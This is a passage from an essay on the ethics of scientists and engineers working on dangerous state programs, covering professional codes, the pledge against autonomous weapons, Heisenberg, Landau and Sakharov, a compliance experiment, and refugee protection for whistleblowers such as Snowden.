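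Special knowledge is a weaker reason to demand sacrifice. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, argues that scientists cannot put all the blame for dangerous technology on engineers and politicians, because scientists are best placed to see what a discovery might do. Journé and Reppy, in *Paris workshop on Science, Ethics, and Society*, their account of a 2003 Pugwash meeting, write that responsibility depends on access to information and influence over decisions. This explains why the duty falls on a researcher and not on her neighbour, but it does not show that she must give up more than anyone else with the same knowledge and influence. A hiker who notices a crack in a dam has to warn the town, but noticing it does not by itself oblige her to risk her life to do so.

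The public's reliance on a profession could raise the limit, as the village's reliance does for the guard. Patients cannot check a surgeon's skill, so they trust the profession to do it, and the law lets only licensed doctors operate. AI developers need no licence. Cherri Pancake, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, introduced its code, ACM (2018), by writing that society "needs to be assured that we are committed to ethical conduct". But McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill surveyed 105 experienced American developers for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), and only 39 already knew that the association had a code. The public can hardly have relied on a code that most of the developers surveyed had not heard of. But if legislators had dropped a law against autonomous weapons because leading AI scientists had promised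 never to build them, those scientists would be in the guard's position.

### What the documents ask for

The IEEE, the main international society of electrical engineers, also has a code, which is shorter than the ACM's. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Joseph Rotblat proposed a voluntary oath for scientists, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors, and he later recommended a pledge written by American students in the Pugwash movement. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2017) is addressed to governments. According to IYBSSD2022, the website of an international year of science, it does not have the status of law.

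| Document | Refusing work | Reporting danger | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | A professional's own ethical judgment is the "final guide" to taking an assignment | A duty; whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act | Anyone who breaks an unethical rule must accept responsibility for it |
| IEEE code | Not mentioned | Members must promptly disclose dangers to the public | Not mentioned |
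| Student Pugwash pledge | Signers will not use their education to harm people | Not mentioned | Signers accept that the demands on them may be great |
| UNESCO Recommendation | A right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience | A right and a responsibility | Governments should protect researchers' rights |

The two societies' codes and the Recommendation all make reporting a duty, but none plainly requires anyone to refuse to take part. The common view is the reverse, since it is stricter about taking part than about keeping quiet. The likely reason is that engineering codes developed around projects such as bridges and boilers, which are legitimate but can have dangerous faults. The ethics board of NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, has considered the case of an engineer who would finish one munitions project but refuse any later ones. The board asked whether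 he could ethically refuse, not whether he had to.

Rotblat was franker about the risks. In the same lecture, he said whistleblowing should become part of a scientist's ethos, but that it might bring reprisals, and Mordechai Vanunu's punishment showed how severe they could be. His proposal, like the societies' codes, does not specify how much punishment would release a scientist from the duty.

Of these documents, the ACM's code has the clearest penalties. Its enforcement procedures let the association admonish members, bar them from its conferences, suspend them or expel them. But Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting of the 2018 code, as saying that discipline "didn't happen a lot" under the previous version. Expelled developers can also keep working because, unlike surgeons, they don't need a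 licence. Penalties this mild give almost nobody a new reason to refuse a weapons contract.

Professional bodies do more to discipline members than to help them. The ACM forbids its members to retaliate against people who report breaches of its code, but a government or a company that isn't a member can ignore the rule. IEEE tells engineers in its code to support colleagues who follow it, but its *Ethics Reporting Line* does not accept complaints about members' employers, and advises members who need ethical help with an employer to "seek their own counsel or consult their employers". The engineer with the faulty targeting system would have to disclose the danger promptly and find her own lawyer.

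In 1975 the IEEE filed a brief in a lawsuit brought by three engineers who had lost their jobs after warning about the automatic controls on San Francisco's new trains. It asked the court to treat an engineer's duty to protect the public as part of the employment contract. The engineers settled before the court ruled.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced Dean's pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis signed in his own name. In the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signers say they will not "participate in" or "support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons. The text does not define "support" and sets no penalty for breaking the pledge.

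When Google gave the Pentagon access to its AI for any lawful purpose in 2026, Turner argued that the pledge's signers at Google had to act. He wrote that a pledge "binds, even when it is personally costly". He thought their honest options were to explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer held it, or quit.

The signers owe something to anyone who relied on their pledge, even if the pledge was not a promise. They wrote that they "opt to hold ourselves to a high standard", which sounds like a resolution, and a person can drop a resolution without wronging anyone. But they published it and invited governments and companies to join them. An engineer might have turned down arms work, or joined DeepMind, partly because DeepMind's leaders had signed. The signers probably owe such an engineer less than the guard owes her village, since nobody had kept watch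 for the signers in return.

The signers also cannot easily argue that changed circumstances release them from the pledge. Hassabis defended Google's looser principles in 2025 by saying that the world had become much more dangerous. But the pledge includes a warning that one group acting alone could start an arms race, so the signers had foreseen this kind of pressure. Their promise to resist it would be worth little if the same pressure released them from it.

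A better defence is that signing the contract does not amount to supporting autonomous weapons. According to reports that Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the contract says the AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google also withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. It blamed a lack of resources, though Bloomberg saw records of an internal ethics review. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He says that the military wants such weapons and that Google has given up its power to restrict what the military does with the AI.

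What the pledge forbids depends on how broadly one reads "support". If supplying any general tool to an army counts, makers of office software and computer chips support autonomous weapons, and few signers would have kept their word. But if only building the weapon counts, the word adds nothing to "participate". A sensible reading lies between the two and takes account of a person's position. Dean came close to support, because he helped lead the work on Gemini, the model Google was supplying, and knew what the customer wanted. An engineer who used Gemini to route power through electricity grids could have signed the same pledge and stayed in the job without breaking it.

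Some employees thought they should stay to keep their influence. Turner questions how much influence they had, given that the contract contained no binding limits. His evidence is good for this contract but weaker for others, because people inside Google may have helped to stop the drone project. He also reports that some Pentagon officials became warier of Google because its employees, including Dean, signed the brief supporting Anthropic.

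Even real influence would not fully answer his objection. The signers promised to stay out of the work, not to do whatever would lead to the fewest autonomous weapons, and a promise that lapses whenever breaking it seems useful gives nobody any assurance. Turner adds that when signers stay silent, governments and companies learn to discount the next commitment. Influence can still justify breaking the pledge if the stakes are high enough, just as Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot one captive to save 19. But a signer who breaks it for this reason should say so publicly, because other people may still be counting on the pledge.

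When Dean left Google in August, Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge, although nothing public connects his departure with the contract. That judgement is generous because, if staying was a breach, Dean was in breach for more than three months after the contract became public, and leaving ended the breach without undoing it. His motive matters less. A person can fulfil a pledge for unrelated reasons, but others then learn little about whether to trust him again.

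### Does reading a code change what people do?

McNamara and colleagues tested the ACM code on 105 professionals and 63 software engineering students. They asked each person to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Roughly half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or answered "unsure", in each of 11 scenarios.

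The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled Volkswagen's fraud, in which software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that cheated a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

With only about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 10 percentage points, and perhaps one of 20. McNamara and colleagues also note that they measured only what people said they would do. Nobody stood to lose a job by choosing the honest answer, and a code that had no effect under those conditions would probably do little for an engineer whose job was at risk. Several earlier studies of codes in other fields found fewer unethical choices, while others found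 no effect.

A news story may have influenced students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal chose to write the cheating software. But students were not randomly assigned to hear about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

Codes may fail partly because developers who recognise a wrong are afraid to act on it. In July 2026 ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, reported on a review of 26 attempts to teach engineers ethics, and only 27% of them aimed to build courage or confidence. Koepsell suggests that codes also fail when no institution can enforce them. Doctors went on abusing research subjects after the Nuremberg Code set out the principles in 1947, and he credits the later improvement to institutions such as review boards, which could stop a study before it began. Weapons researchers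 do not need approval from a comparable board to start a project.

### Demanding sacrifice without offering protection

It seems unfair for a professional society to tell engineers to risk their jobs and then refuse to help them. Barry and Øverland's point about rescuers applies here, since members who would not contribute to a colleague's legal costs have little standing to expel her for keeping quiet. But the society's failure to help her does not weaken the public's claim to be warned about a faulty bridge, because the people under it have done nothing wrong. A code without protection can fairly remind an engineer of duties she already has, but it cannot fairly add heavier ones, because the society would be asking her for a sacrifice and giving nothing in return. Participants at the 2003 Pugwash meeting agreed that those drafting codes should pay attention to protecting people who report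 illegal work.

Researchers can provide some of the protection themselves by refusing together. The engineer with the targeting system would lose two years of healthy life by refusing alone, and her limit is five. Suppose 20 engineers left together and lowered the chance of the deaths by 40 percentage points. That averages two points each, compared with one point if she refused alone, so her limit doubles to ten years. Her loss might also shrink to six months, because other employers could not easily shun all 20.

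The number of researchers who sign a pledge matters less than whether the state can find others to do the work. In 1957 eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue, declared that none of them would help to make, test or use atomic weapons. The government would have struggled to replace them all. They also risked little, since the government had not asked them to build a bomb.

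A larger group is harder to keep united. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified contracts before the Pentagon agreement, but when Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement. He had avoided planning a mass resignation because executives could offer a few senior people large bonuses to stay, and the others would then lose heart. In Japan, a pledge not to work on weapons of mass destruction drew fewer than 100 signatures, mostly from non-scientists. Journé and Reppy report that this was partly because people would sign only if their organisation did.

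A conditional pledge deals with part of this problem. Each engineer promises to leave if, say, 19 others make the same promise, so nobody has to go first and everyone knows when enough have signed. The pledge cannot stop an employer from paying some of them to stay. In a closed state it may be too dangerous to try, because the police could treat the list of names as a conspiracy. Where engineers can use one safely, it binds them more tightly than a professional code does. Once all twenty have signed and the first few have resigned, anyone who stays for a bonus leaves those colleagues with less support against the employer, after they gave up their jobs relying on her promise.

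## How should scientists who stayed and served be judged?

Most scientists in dangerous state programs stay and do the work, without ever signing a pledge or resigning. If the government later falls or relents, many say they had privately opposed it all along. So many Germans said this after 1945 that Germans debated publicly whether private opposition deserved any credit.

### Inner emigration

Inner emigration means conforming outwardly under a dictatorship while privately withdrawing from its aims. The term became famous through a quarrel over the novelist Thomas Mann, who was abroad soon after Hitler took power in 1933 and did not go back. In August 1945 the writer Walter von Molo published an open letter asking him to return from California. The novelist Frank Thiess then wrote an article praising the inner emigrants, himself included. He said they had kept a part of themselves that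 Hitler could not conquer, and had learned more from staying than Mann had from watching. According to the German Exile Archive's *Exile Debates*, critics accused Mann of following Germany's tragedy "from the box and rear stall seats of abroad".

Mann refused to return, answering that books printed in Germany under Hitler smelled of blood and shame and should all be pulped. This was unfair to some harmless books, including two of his own novels, published in Berlin in 1933 and 1934. Nicolaysen (2015) sees the quarrel as an organised campaign against Mann from the start, in a country where many people regarded exiles as traitors rather than victims.

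Thiess was right that people abroad easily underestimate the strain of living under a dictatorship. But he wanted credit for an attitude that nobody could check. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt mentions Otto Bradfisch, who commanded a unit that shot at least 15,000 people and later told a German court that he had always been "inwardly opposed" to the killings.

A novelist who withdraws can at least stop writing what the propaganda ministry wants. But a physicist who hates the government while calculating the yield of its bomb withholds only his approval, and the government can build the bomb without it. He has a better claim to credit if he also partly refuses to cooperate.

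### Landau, the "educated slave"

The Soviet theorist Lev Landau despised the government he worked for. The police arrested him in April 1938 over a leaflet that called for saving socialism from the "criminal Stalinist clique". Physics World (2002) concludes that the leaflet was probably genuine and that Landau had at least approved it. Kapitsa got him released after a year by guaranteeing his behaviour in writing, but the state never withdrew the charges, so Landau was still a political criminal on bail when he joined the atomic project. Stalin dismissed Kapitsa in August 1946.

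Ioffe recalls in *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012) that Landau ran the theory group at one of the Soviet atomic project's laboratories in early 1946 and came back every week until 1958. Official documents studied in *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Kiselev, 2008) show that Landau contributed substantially to reactor theory and to the calculations behind the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs.

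The Soviet secret police monitored the physicist Lev Landau through informers and hidden microphones. Bukovsky Archive's *19 December 1957 (KGB) Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) is an unverified English translation of their report. According to the report, in 1952 Landau was determined to do as little as possible on nuclear weapons, and he advised that "every refusal and self-removal from such projects should be done very carefully". In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science if his passport did not identify him as Jewish, but that secret work gave him some influence. That month the Soviet press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders.

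After Stalin died in March, Landau told his colleague Isaak Khalatnikov that he was no longer afraid and would stop working on weapons. Khalatnikov took over the calculations. Two years later, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons tried to bring Landau back. Landau avoided returning by agreeing only to occasional discussions, and afterwards told an informer that there would be none.

Landau stopped soon after the danger eased, so fear was probably his main reason for taking part. The KGB suspected that he withdrew because he wanted to travel abroad, which people with nuclear secrets could not do. He may have had both motives, but the hope of travel does not explain what he said in 1952.

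It is harder to tell whether his reluctance harmed the program. According to the same KGB report, he performed his assigned tasks "in good faith". He may have solved the problems he was given and volunteered nothing more, in which case the program lost only the ideas he kept to himself.

### Heisenberg and the hidden microphones

Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) suggested that German physicists had kept the atomic bomb from Hitler for moral reasons. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Werner Heisenberg had deliberately held the project back. But Heisenberg told Jungk in a letter that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler, according to Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him. Jungk printed part of the letter but left this out.

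The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the Allies interned Heisenberg and nine other German scientists in July 1945. British officers recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Heisenberg laughed when another prisoner wondered whether they were being recorded. The British later reused the discs, so historians depend mainly on English translations of the passages the officers thought important.

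German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* covers the evening of 6 August, when the prisoners heard about Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's closest colleague, said they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Von Weizsäcker also said they had all been convinced a bomb could not be finished during the war, and that the Allies would have smashed the factories anyway. Either belief could have kept them from building a bomb, even if they had no objection on principle.

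Heisenberg said he had been glad "at the bottom of my heart" to be building a reactor instead of a bomb. He added that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Their reluctance may have been fear of failure, although his words suggest conscience. Erich Bagge, who was held prisoner with him, remarked that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb that did not work, all its physicists would have lost their heads.

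Heisenberg also told Hahn that he had never worked out how much pure uranium-235 a bomb needed. That night he spoke first of two tons and later of about one, both many times the real amount. In *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy infer that he did not understand bomb physics in any depth. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought the same mistake proved that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb, since he could have found the answer if he had tried. Neither reading supports Powers, because Heisenberg could not have held back a design he had never worked out. Bethe's reading does leave open a weaker defence, that Heisenberg preferred not to find out.

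Max von Laue, who was also at Farm Hall, wrote in a 1959 letter that the prisoners had developed their story over meals after Hiroshima. By his account, von Weizsäcker led these conversations and Heisenberg was mostly silent. Von Laue wrote, "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view."

One piece of evidence for Heisenberg is older than this story. In 1941, Fritz Houtermans sent a message to America saying that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. The claim could not have been invented at Farm Hall, but it was second-hand, and Houtermans did not say what Heisenberg had done to cause any delay. Heisenberg's lecture to senior Nazi officials in February 1942 is evidence against him. He told them that a reactor could produce a new explosive, which is hard to explain if he wanted them to lose interest.

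Heisenberg's defenders also rely on his visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. In a letter to Jungk, which American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen* (2008) prints in part, Heisenberg recalled asking Bohr whether physicists should work on uranium in wartime, but warned that his memory might deceive him. After reading the version Jungk printed, Bohr drafted several replies but never sent them. Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002) summarises these drafts, in which Bohr remembered Heisenberg as confident of a German victory and as saying that he was leading an all-out German effort to develop atomic weapons.

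Bohr was writing at least sixteen years after the visit, and he may have misunderstood a man who was speaking in hints for fear of the Gestapo. But even if Heisenberg accurately remembered hoping for an agreement between physicists on both sides, that does not show that he slowed the German work while he waited for one. He was probably relieved that a bomb seemed out of reach, which is to his credit as a person, but his relief did not hinder the program.

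### Sakharov, who worked willingly

Andrei Sakharov twice turned down invitations to join the Soviet atomic project because he preferred pure physics. In 1948 the government assigned his teacher Igor Tamm and several of Tamm's students to study a hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov soon proposed a design with alternating layers of light and heavy elements. The Soviet Union tested it successfully in August 1953. Sakharov had no choice about moving to the secret city where the designers lived, but he worked enthusiastically and never claimed to have held back. He believed that neither superpower would dare to attack if both had such weapons.

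Sakharov's doubts began when a hydrogen bomb test in November 1955 killed a soldier and a small child. He taught himself enough genetics to estimate that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would cause 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years by spreading radioactive carbon. He tried to persuade Nikita Khrushchev to stop testing, but Khrushchev told him to leave politics to those who understood it. Sakharov then helped build the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in October 1961. The next year he failed to prevent a test he thought duplicated another, and he put his head on his desk and wept. He had more success in 1963, when he encouraged the government to accept a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

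In 1968 an essay by Sakharov on nuclear war and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the authorities barred him from secret work. He became the country's best-known defender of human rights. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years. Doctors there force-fed him when he went on hunger strike.

If Sakharov was right that a balance of terror would prevent war, he may have done nothing wrong by building the bomb. If he was mistaken, his later courage as a dissident is a good reason to admire him, but it does not make the earlier work right. His dissent also depended on that work, because the state hesitated to imprison a man it had three times named a Hero of Socialist Labour. A young physicist who had refused in 1948 would have had no such protection. But few researchers could sensibly plan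 to serve now and dissent later, since most of Sakharov's colleagues served as long as he did and never dissented in public.

### Three tests for holding back

A scientist who says he held back deserves some credit if the program got less from him as a result, if there is evidence besides his own later account, and if other people did not suffer for his reluctance.

| | Did the program get less? | Evidence from the time | Cost to other people |
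|---|---|---|---|
| Landau | Perhaps, since he may have kept ideas to himself | KGB reports of what he said in 1952 and 1955 | A colleague had to take over his calculations |
| Heisenberg | No clear sign of it | Houtermans's second-hand message of 1941 | Other men had to serve in the army in place of physicists whom the project kept at home |
| Sakharov | No, he supplied some of its main ideas | He never claimed to have held back | Fallout from the tests harmed people who had no say |

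A gifted scientist who holds back may still help a program more than an ordinary one who works hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Landau could have contributed 100 units of useful work but gave only 70. If his replacement would have contributed only 50, the program was still 20 units better off because he stayed. George's older colleague assumed that the replacement would achieve more than George, which is often untrue of the most talented people.

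Evidence from the time is often missing, because someone who is secretly working slowly has good reason not to write it down. Its absence doesn't prove that a scientist who later claims to have done this is lying. What he did when the danger eased can help show whether he is telling the truth. Landau stopped as soon as he thought he safely could. A scientist who says that only fear kept him working is much harder to believe if he asked for a larger laboratory after the dictator died.

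The risk to other people is easy to overlook. In a closed state, officials may treat a missed deadline as sabotage and punish an assistant for it. A famous professor who works slowly because he knows they will not punish him may be putting his most junior colleague in danger. He should at least arrange the delay so that any blame falls on him, for example by signing the faulty calculation himself.

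Staying can also protect colleagues. The Independent's *Obituary* of the bomb designer Yuli Khariton recalls Landau's remark that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence, meaning that Stalin spared physicists because he needed the bomb. If so, their safety depended on the weapon's success, and the scientists who worked hard on it did more to protect their colleagues than those who held back.

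### What they knew and what else they could have done

It is only fair to judge Heisenberg and Sakharov by what they knew or could have found out. Heisenberg did not know that Germany would never come close to a bomb, and Sakharov did not know that no hydrogen bomb would be dropped on a city to this day. In September 1939 Heisenberg could not have known about Auschwitz, which did not yet exist as a camp. But he had seen the regime drive out his Jewish colleagues, and an SS newspaper had called him a "white Jew" in 1937 for defending Einstein's physics.

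Scientists can't excuse their ignorance of a danger by saying it is clear only in hindsight if a simple question would have revealed it at the time. Shortly before the 1953 test, a physicist trained in meteorology pointed out to Sakharov's team that fallout would drift over nearby villages. The team used an American manual to work out where it would go, and the authorities moved thousands of people. The team could have asked about fallout much earlier.

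The alternatives open to each man also matter. Heisenberg visited the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down colleagues who urged him to stay, and went home shortly before the war. That autumn the army told Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the physics institute in Berlin, to become a German citizen or step aside, and he left for America. Von Laue remained at the same institute but kept out of the uranium work. Landau, by contrast, could not emigrate, and refusing might have sent him back to prison. He probably did more for Stalin's bomb than Heisenberg did for Hitler's, but he deserves less blame.

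Heisenberg was lucky that his government gave up on a bomb. If separating uranium had been easier, the government might have ordered him to build one, and nobody can know whether he would have obeyed. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described this kind of luck in *Moral Luck* (1979). A man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina, might have become an officer if he had stayed. Nagel saw that this leaves us uncomfortable, because we blame the officer and not the emigrant.

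One response is that luck affects what a person has to answer for but not how good a person he is. If Heisenberg had made the same choices and his research had led to the destruction of London, he would have had far more to answer for and owed far more to the survivors, but his motives in 1939 would have been the same. On this view, he deserves neither credit for refusing nor blame for obeying an order he never received.

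### How many people would refuse?

People who condemn Heisenberg or Landau often assume they would have acted better. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested a similar assumption in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), an experiment with 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter told each student about a planned study of sensory deprivation, which was in fact invented. He said that an earlier version had made people panic and hallucinate, and that the researchers had not let some of them stop. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects. The room where the student was to write it had forms for reporting the study to a research ethics committee, and a box to post them in.

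The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| | Complied and reported nothing | Refused but did not report | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 others predicted they would do | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |

The second group thought less well of their fellow students, but still expected only about 19% of them to comply. Personality tests did little to show who would refuse.

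The gap between predicted and actual behaviour is far too large to be sampling error. With 149 participants, the true rate of compliance among students like these is probably between 70% and 83%. A critic's claim that he would have refused is therefore very weak evidence that he would have. He may be right, but most of the students who made similar predictions would presumably have been wrong.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether the people who complied were to blame. They had only a few minutes to think, with an authority figure nearby, while Heisenberg and Landau had years. They also faced no punishment, so the result does not show how people respond to a threat of prison. If anything, it suggests that people often comply without fearing punishment. A student who refused would have faced only an awkward moment, which is well below any plausible limit on the personal cost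 a duty can demand, so it cannot excuse those who complied.

An act does not become right because most people would do it. If three quarters of the students were willing to mislead their friends about a dangerous study, then three quarters were willing to do something wrong. Their numbers are a better argument for mild blame, because pressure that works on so many ordinary people is evidently hard to resist. But almost a quarter resisted by refusing, reporting or both, so the others still had a choice.

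### Who may blame them?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that people can be correct that an act was wrong and still lose the right to condemn it, because they did the same thing or share responsibility for it. The officials who kept Landau under threat had lost the right to reproach him for working on their bomb. A physicist who has never faced a comparable threat has not lost that right on either ground, but should be modest in judging him.

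Allied scientists who had made weapons themselves were in a more awkward position when judging the Germans. Philip Morrison, who had helped to assemble the Nagasaki bomb, wrote in 1947 that German physicists had worked for their military as well as their circumstances allowed. He did not condemn them for making weapons, as he had done, but he could not forgive them for working for the cause of Himmler and Auschwitz. That distinction answers the charge of hypocrisy, though not completely for someone who thinks bombing Nagasaki was also a crime.

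Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, had a different basis for judging. He had been Heisenberg's friend and host in America, and the Nazis had murdered his parents. Von Laue doubted that a man with such a loss could write about German physicists impartially. That doubt might have been justified for some of Goudsmit's technical conclusions, but a person does not need to be impartial to have a grievance. The victims of a regime may reproach those who served it even if the victims cannot be sure they would have behaved better.

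Thiess argued that exiles could not judge those who had stayed. If he was right, nobody could judge people who served a dictatorship except others who had lived under it, many of whom had served it too. Mann had lost his home and his citizenship, and he was entitled to an opinion about those who stayed. But his own record was a reason for patience with them, because he did not break publicly with the regime until 1936, partly in the hope of keeping his German readers.

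### What they owe afterwards

Deciding that a scientist acted wrongly doesn't settle how much to blame him, and neither judgment settles what he should do next. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had stayed in Germany with his Jewish wife, drew a similar distinction in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). He left crimes to the courts, and held that only a person's own conscience, helped by friends who care about him, can judge his moral guilt. But he thought that all citizens, even those who had opposed their state, were liable for what it had done and had to help pay for the damage.

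This means that a scientist with an excuse can still have duties. Landau may have had a complete excuse for his calculations, but he knew things about the weapons that the people living near the test sites did not, and once he was safe he had some reason to help protect them. Sakharov had much less of an excuse. He calculated the deaths from the tests, argued against testing and helped to end tests in the atmosphere, long before he lost his freedom for dissenting. His case fits well with Barry and Øverland's view that people who have enabled harm must accept greater burdens than bystanders to prevent it.

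A scientist who stayed also owes other people an honest account of what he did, and giving one usually does him little harm once the dictatorship has gone. Heisenberg partly gave one when he told Jungk that he had not been a resister. But at Farm Hall, on the morning after Hiroshima, von Weizsäcker told von Laue that history would record that the Americans and the English had made a bomb, while the Germans under Hitler had developed a peaceful reactor. He was presenting a failure as a moral achievement and leaving the blame for the bomb to the scientists who had fought Hitler.

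## Who can protect researchers who refuse or expose a state program?

Most of the help a researcher can hope for after breaking with her government comes from abroad. Domestic whistleblower law does little for her if the program is secret, and UNESCO, in its Recommendation, only asks governments to protect researchers. Werner Heisenberg had somewhere to go in the summer of 1939 because American colleagues urged him to stay in the United States, but a less famous researcher needs to find a country that will admit her and an employer that will pay her.

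### Who counts as a refugee

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Political opinion is usually the only ground that fits a researcher who objects to a weapon. Under the handbook of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, she can qualify on this ground even if she has never voiced her opinion, provided her convictions are so strong that they would sooner or later bring her into conflict with the authorities.

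The handbook allows no exception to the rule that an applicant must already be outside her own country. The Convention therefore does not protect an engineer whose government won't let her leave, even if she reaches a foreign embassy in her own capital. If she is at a conference in Toronto, she can apply there, even if she had no fear when she left home. Her claim can be based on what she has said in public since leaving.

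Leakers have more difficulty qualifying as refugees, because the handbook says that a refugee is a victim of injustice, "not a fugitive from justice". If a researcher broke a general secrecy law and faces the usual sentence, fear of prosecution does not make her a refugee, even if she acted for political reasons. She may qualify if the prosecution is a pretext for punishing her opinions, or if the punishment would be excessive or arbitrary. Officials may compare the law she broke with their own country's law, which weakens claims made in Britain or the United States, where the law allows no public-interest defence either.

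Refugee law deals more clearly with soldiers who refuse to serve. Under UNHCR's *Guidelines on International Protection No. 10* (2014), conscientious objectors can qualify as refugees if their country offers them neither an exemption nor suitable alternative service, and would force them to fight or punish them disproportionately. The guidelines also cover volunteers who later object, and people who object only to a particular war or to unlawful methods of fighting. But soldiers who can get a discharge or a transfer normally have no claim. Soldiers in technical support jobs seldom have one either, unless they can foresee that their work will contribute to war crimes.

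André Shepherd, an American mechanic who had serviced Apache helicopters in Iraq, applied for asylum in Germany after deserting there in 2007. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that support staff can qualify for refugee status if their work would probably give indispensable help to war crimes. A German court rejected his claim the next year, partly because he had not tried hard enough to leave the army by lawful means. This objection is stronger against an AI engineer at a private company, because she can usually resign and officials can say that nobody is forcing her to take part.

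| Researcher, once abroad | Likely strength of a refugee claim |
|---|---|
| Resigned from a program in a democracy and lost her career | Very weak, since losing one job is not persecution |
| Leaked secrets in a democracy | Weak, unless the sentence would be excessive |
| Forbidden to resign from weapons work in a closed state, with prison for refusing | Fairly strong, since she resembles a conscript with no alternative |
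| Leaked secrets in a closed state | Fairly strong if she faces a secret trial or execution |
| Criticised a closed state's program while living abroad | Strong if officials at home have noticed and would punish her |

The Refugee Convention also excludes anyone seriously suspected of war crimes or crimes against humanity. The engineer whose face-recognition software helped police kill members of a minority might be excluded, although she could plead duress. European human rights law would still forbid governments from sending her back to face torture.

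### Snowden in Russia

Lawyers disagreed about whether Edward Snowden was a refugee. Geoff Gilbert, who then edited the *International Journal of Refugee Law*, argued that Snowden feared prosecution rather than persecution, because American secrecy law was not itself persecutory and prosecutors were not using it merely because he disagreed with the government. Human Rights Watch's *Countries Should Consider Snowden's Asylum Claim Fairly* (2013) had already argued that he could claim to fear serious harm for his opinions, since the law gave whistleblowers no reliable defence and his sentence might be harsh. Amnesty International (2013) said that putting him on trial for revealing human rights violations would be political persecution.

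Gilbert's argument follows the handbook more closely if Snowden faced an ordinary sentence. But Snowden could reasonably fear an excessive one, because a military judge sentenced Chelsea Manning to 35 years in prison in August 2013.

American judges have been fairly generous to foreign whistleblowers. The Federal Bar Association (2013) cites a 2011 ruling that opposition to state corruption may be a political opinion. The National Whistleblower Center quotes an earlier judgment that official retaliation against people who expose corruption can amount to persecution. These rulings would help an engineer who revealed that a general took bribes to approve an unsafe system, but they would help her much less if the system was dangerous and no official had broken the law.

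Snowden's fate depended more on politics than on the legal argument. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, wrote that he had reportedly sought asylum in at least 21 countries while stuck at a Moscow airport. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela offered to take him, but he could not safely reach them. When Bolivia's president flew home from Moscow in July 2013, several European governments closed their airspace to his plane because of a rumour that Snowden was aboard.

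Russia gave Edward Snowden temporary asylum in August 2013 and citizenship in 2022. Vladimir Putin had said that Snowden could stay if he stopped harming "our American partners", and admitted that this sounded strange coming from him. The Russian government gained a famous witness against American surveillance while its security service kept arresting Russian scientists for their contacts with foreigners. Snowden has criticised Russian surveillance laws. But after wrongly doubting that Russia would invade Ukraine, he said he no longer thought it useful to share his views on the subject.

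No public evidence shows that Snowden gave Russia any secrets, but living there has made it easier for critics to call him a traitor. An AI researcher who took shelter with a rival government would face the same accusation, and that government would probably want to learn her training methods as well as hear her warning.

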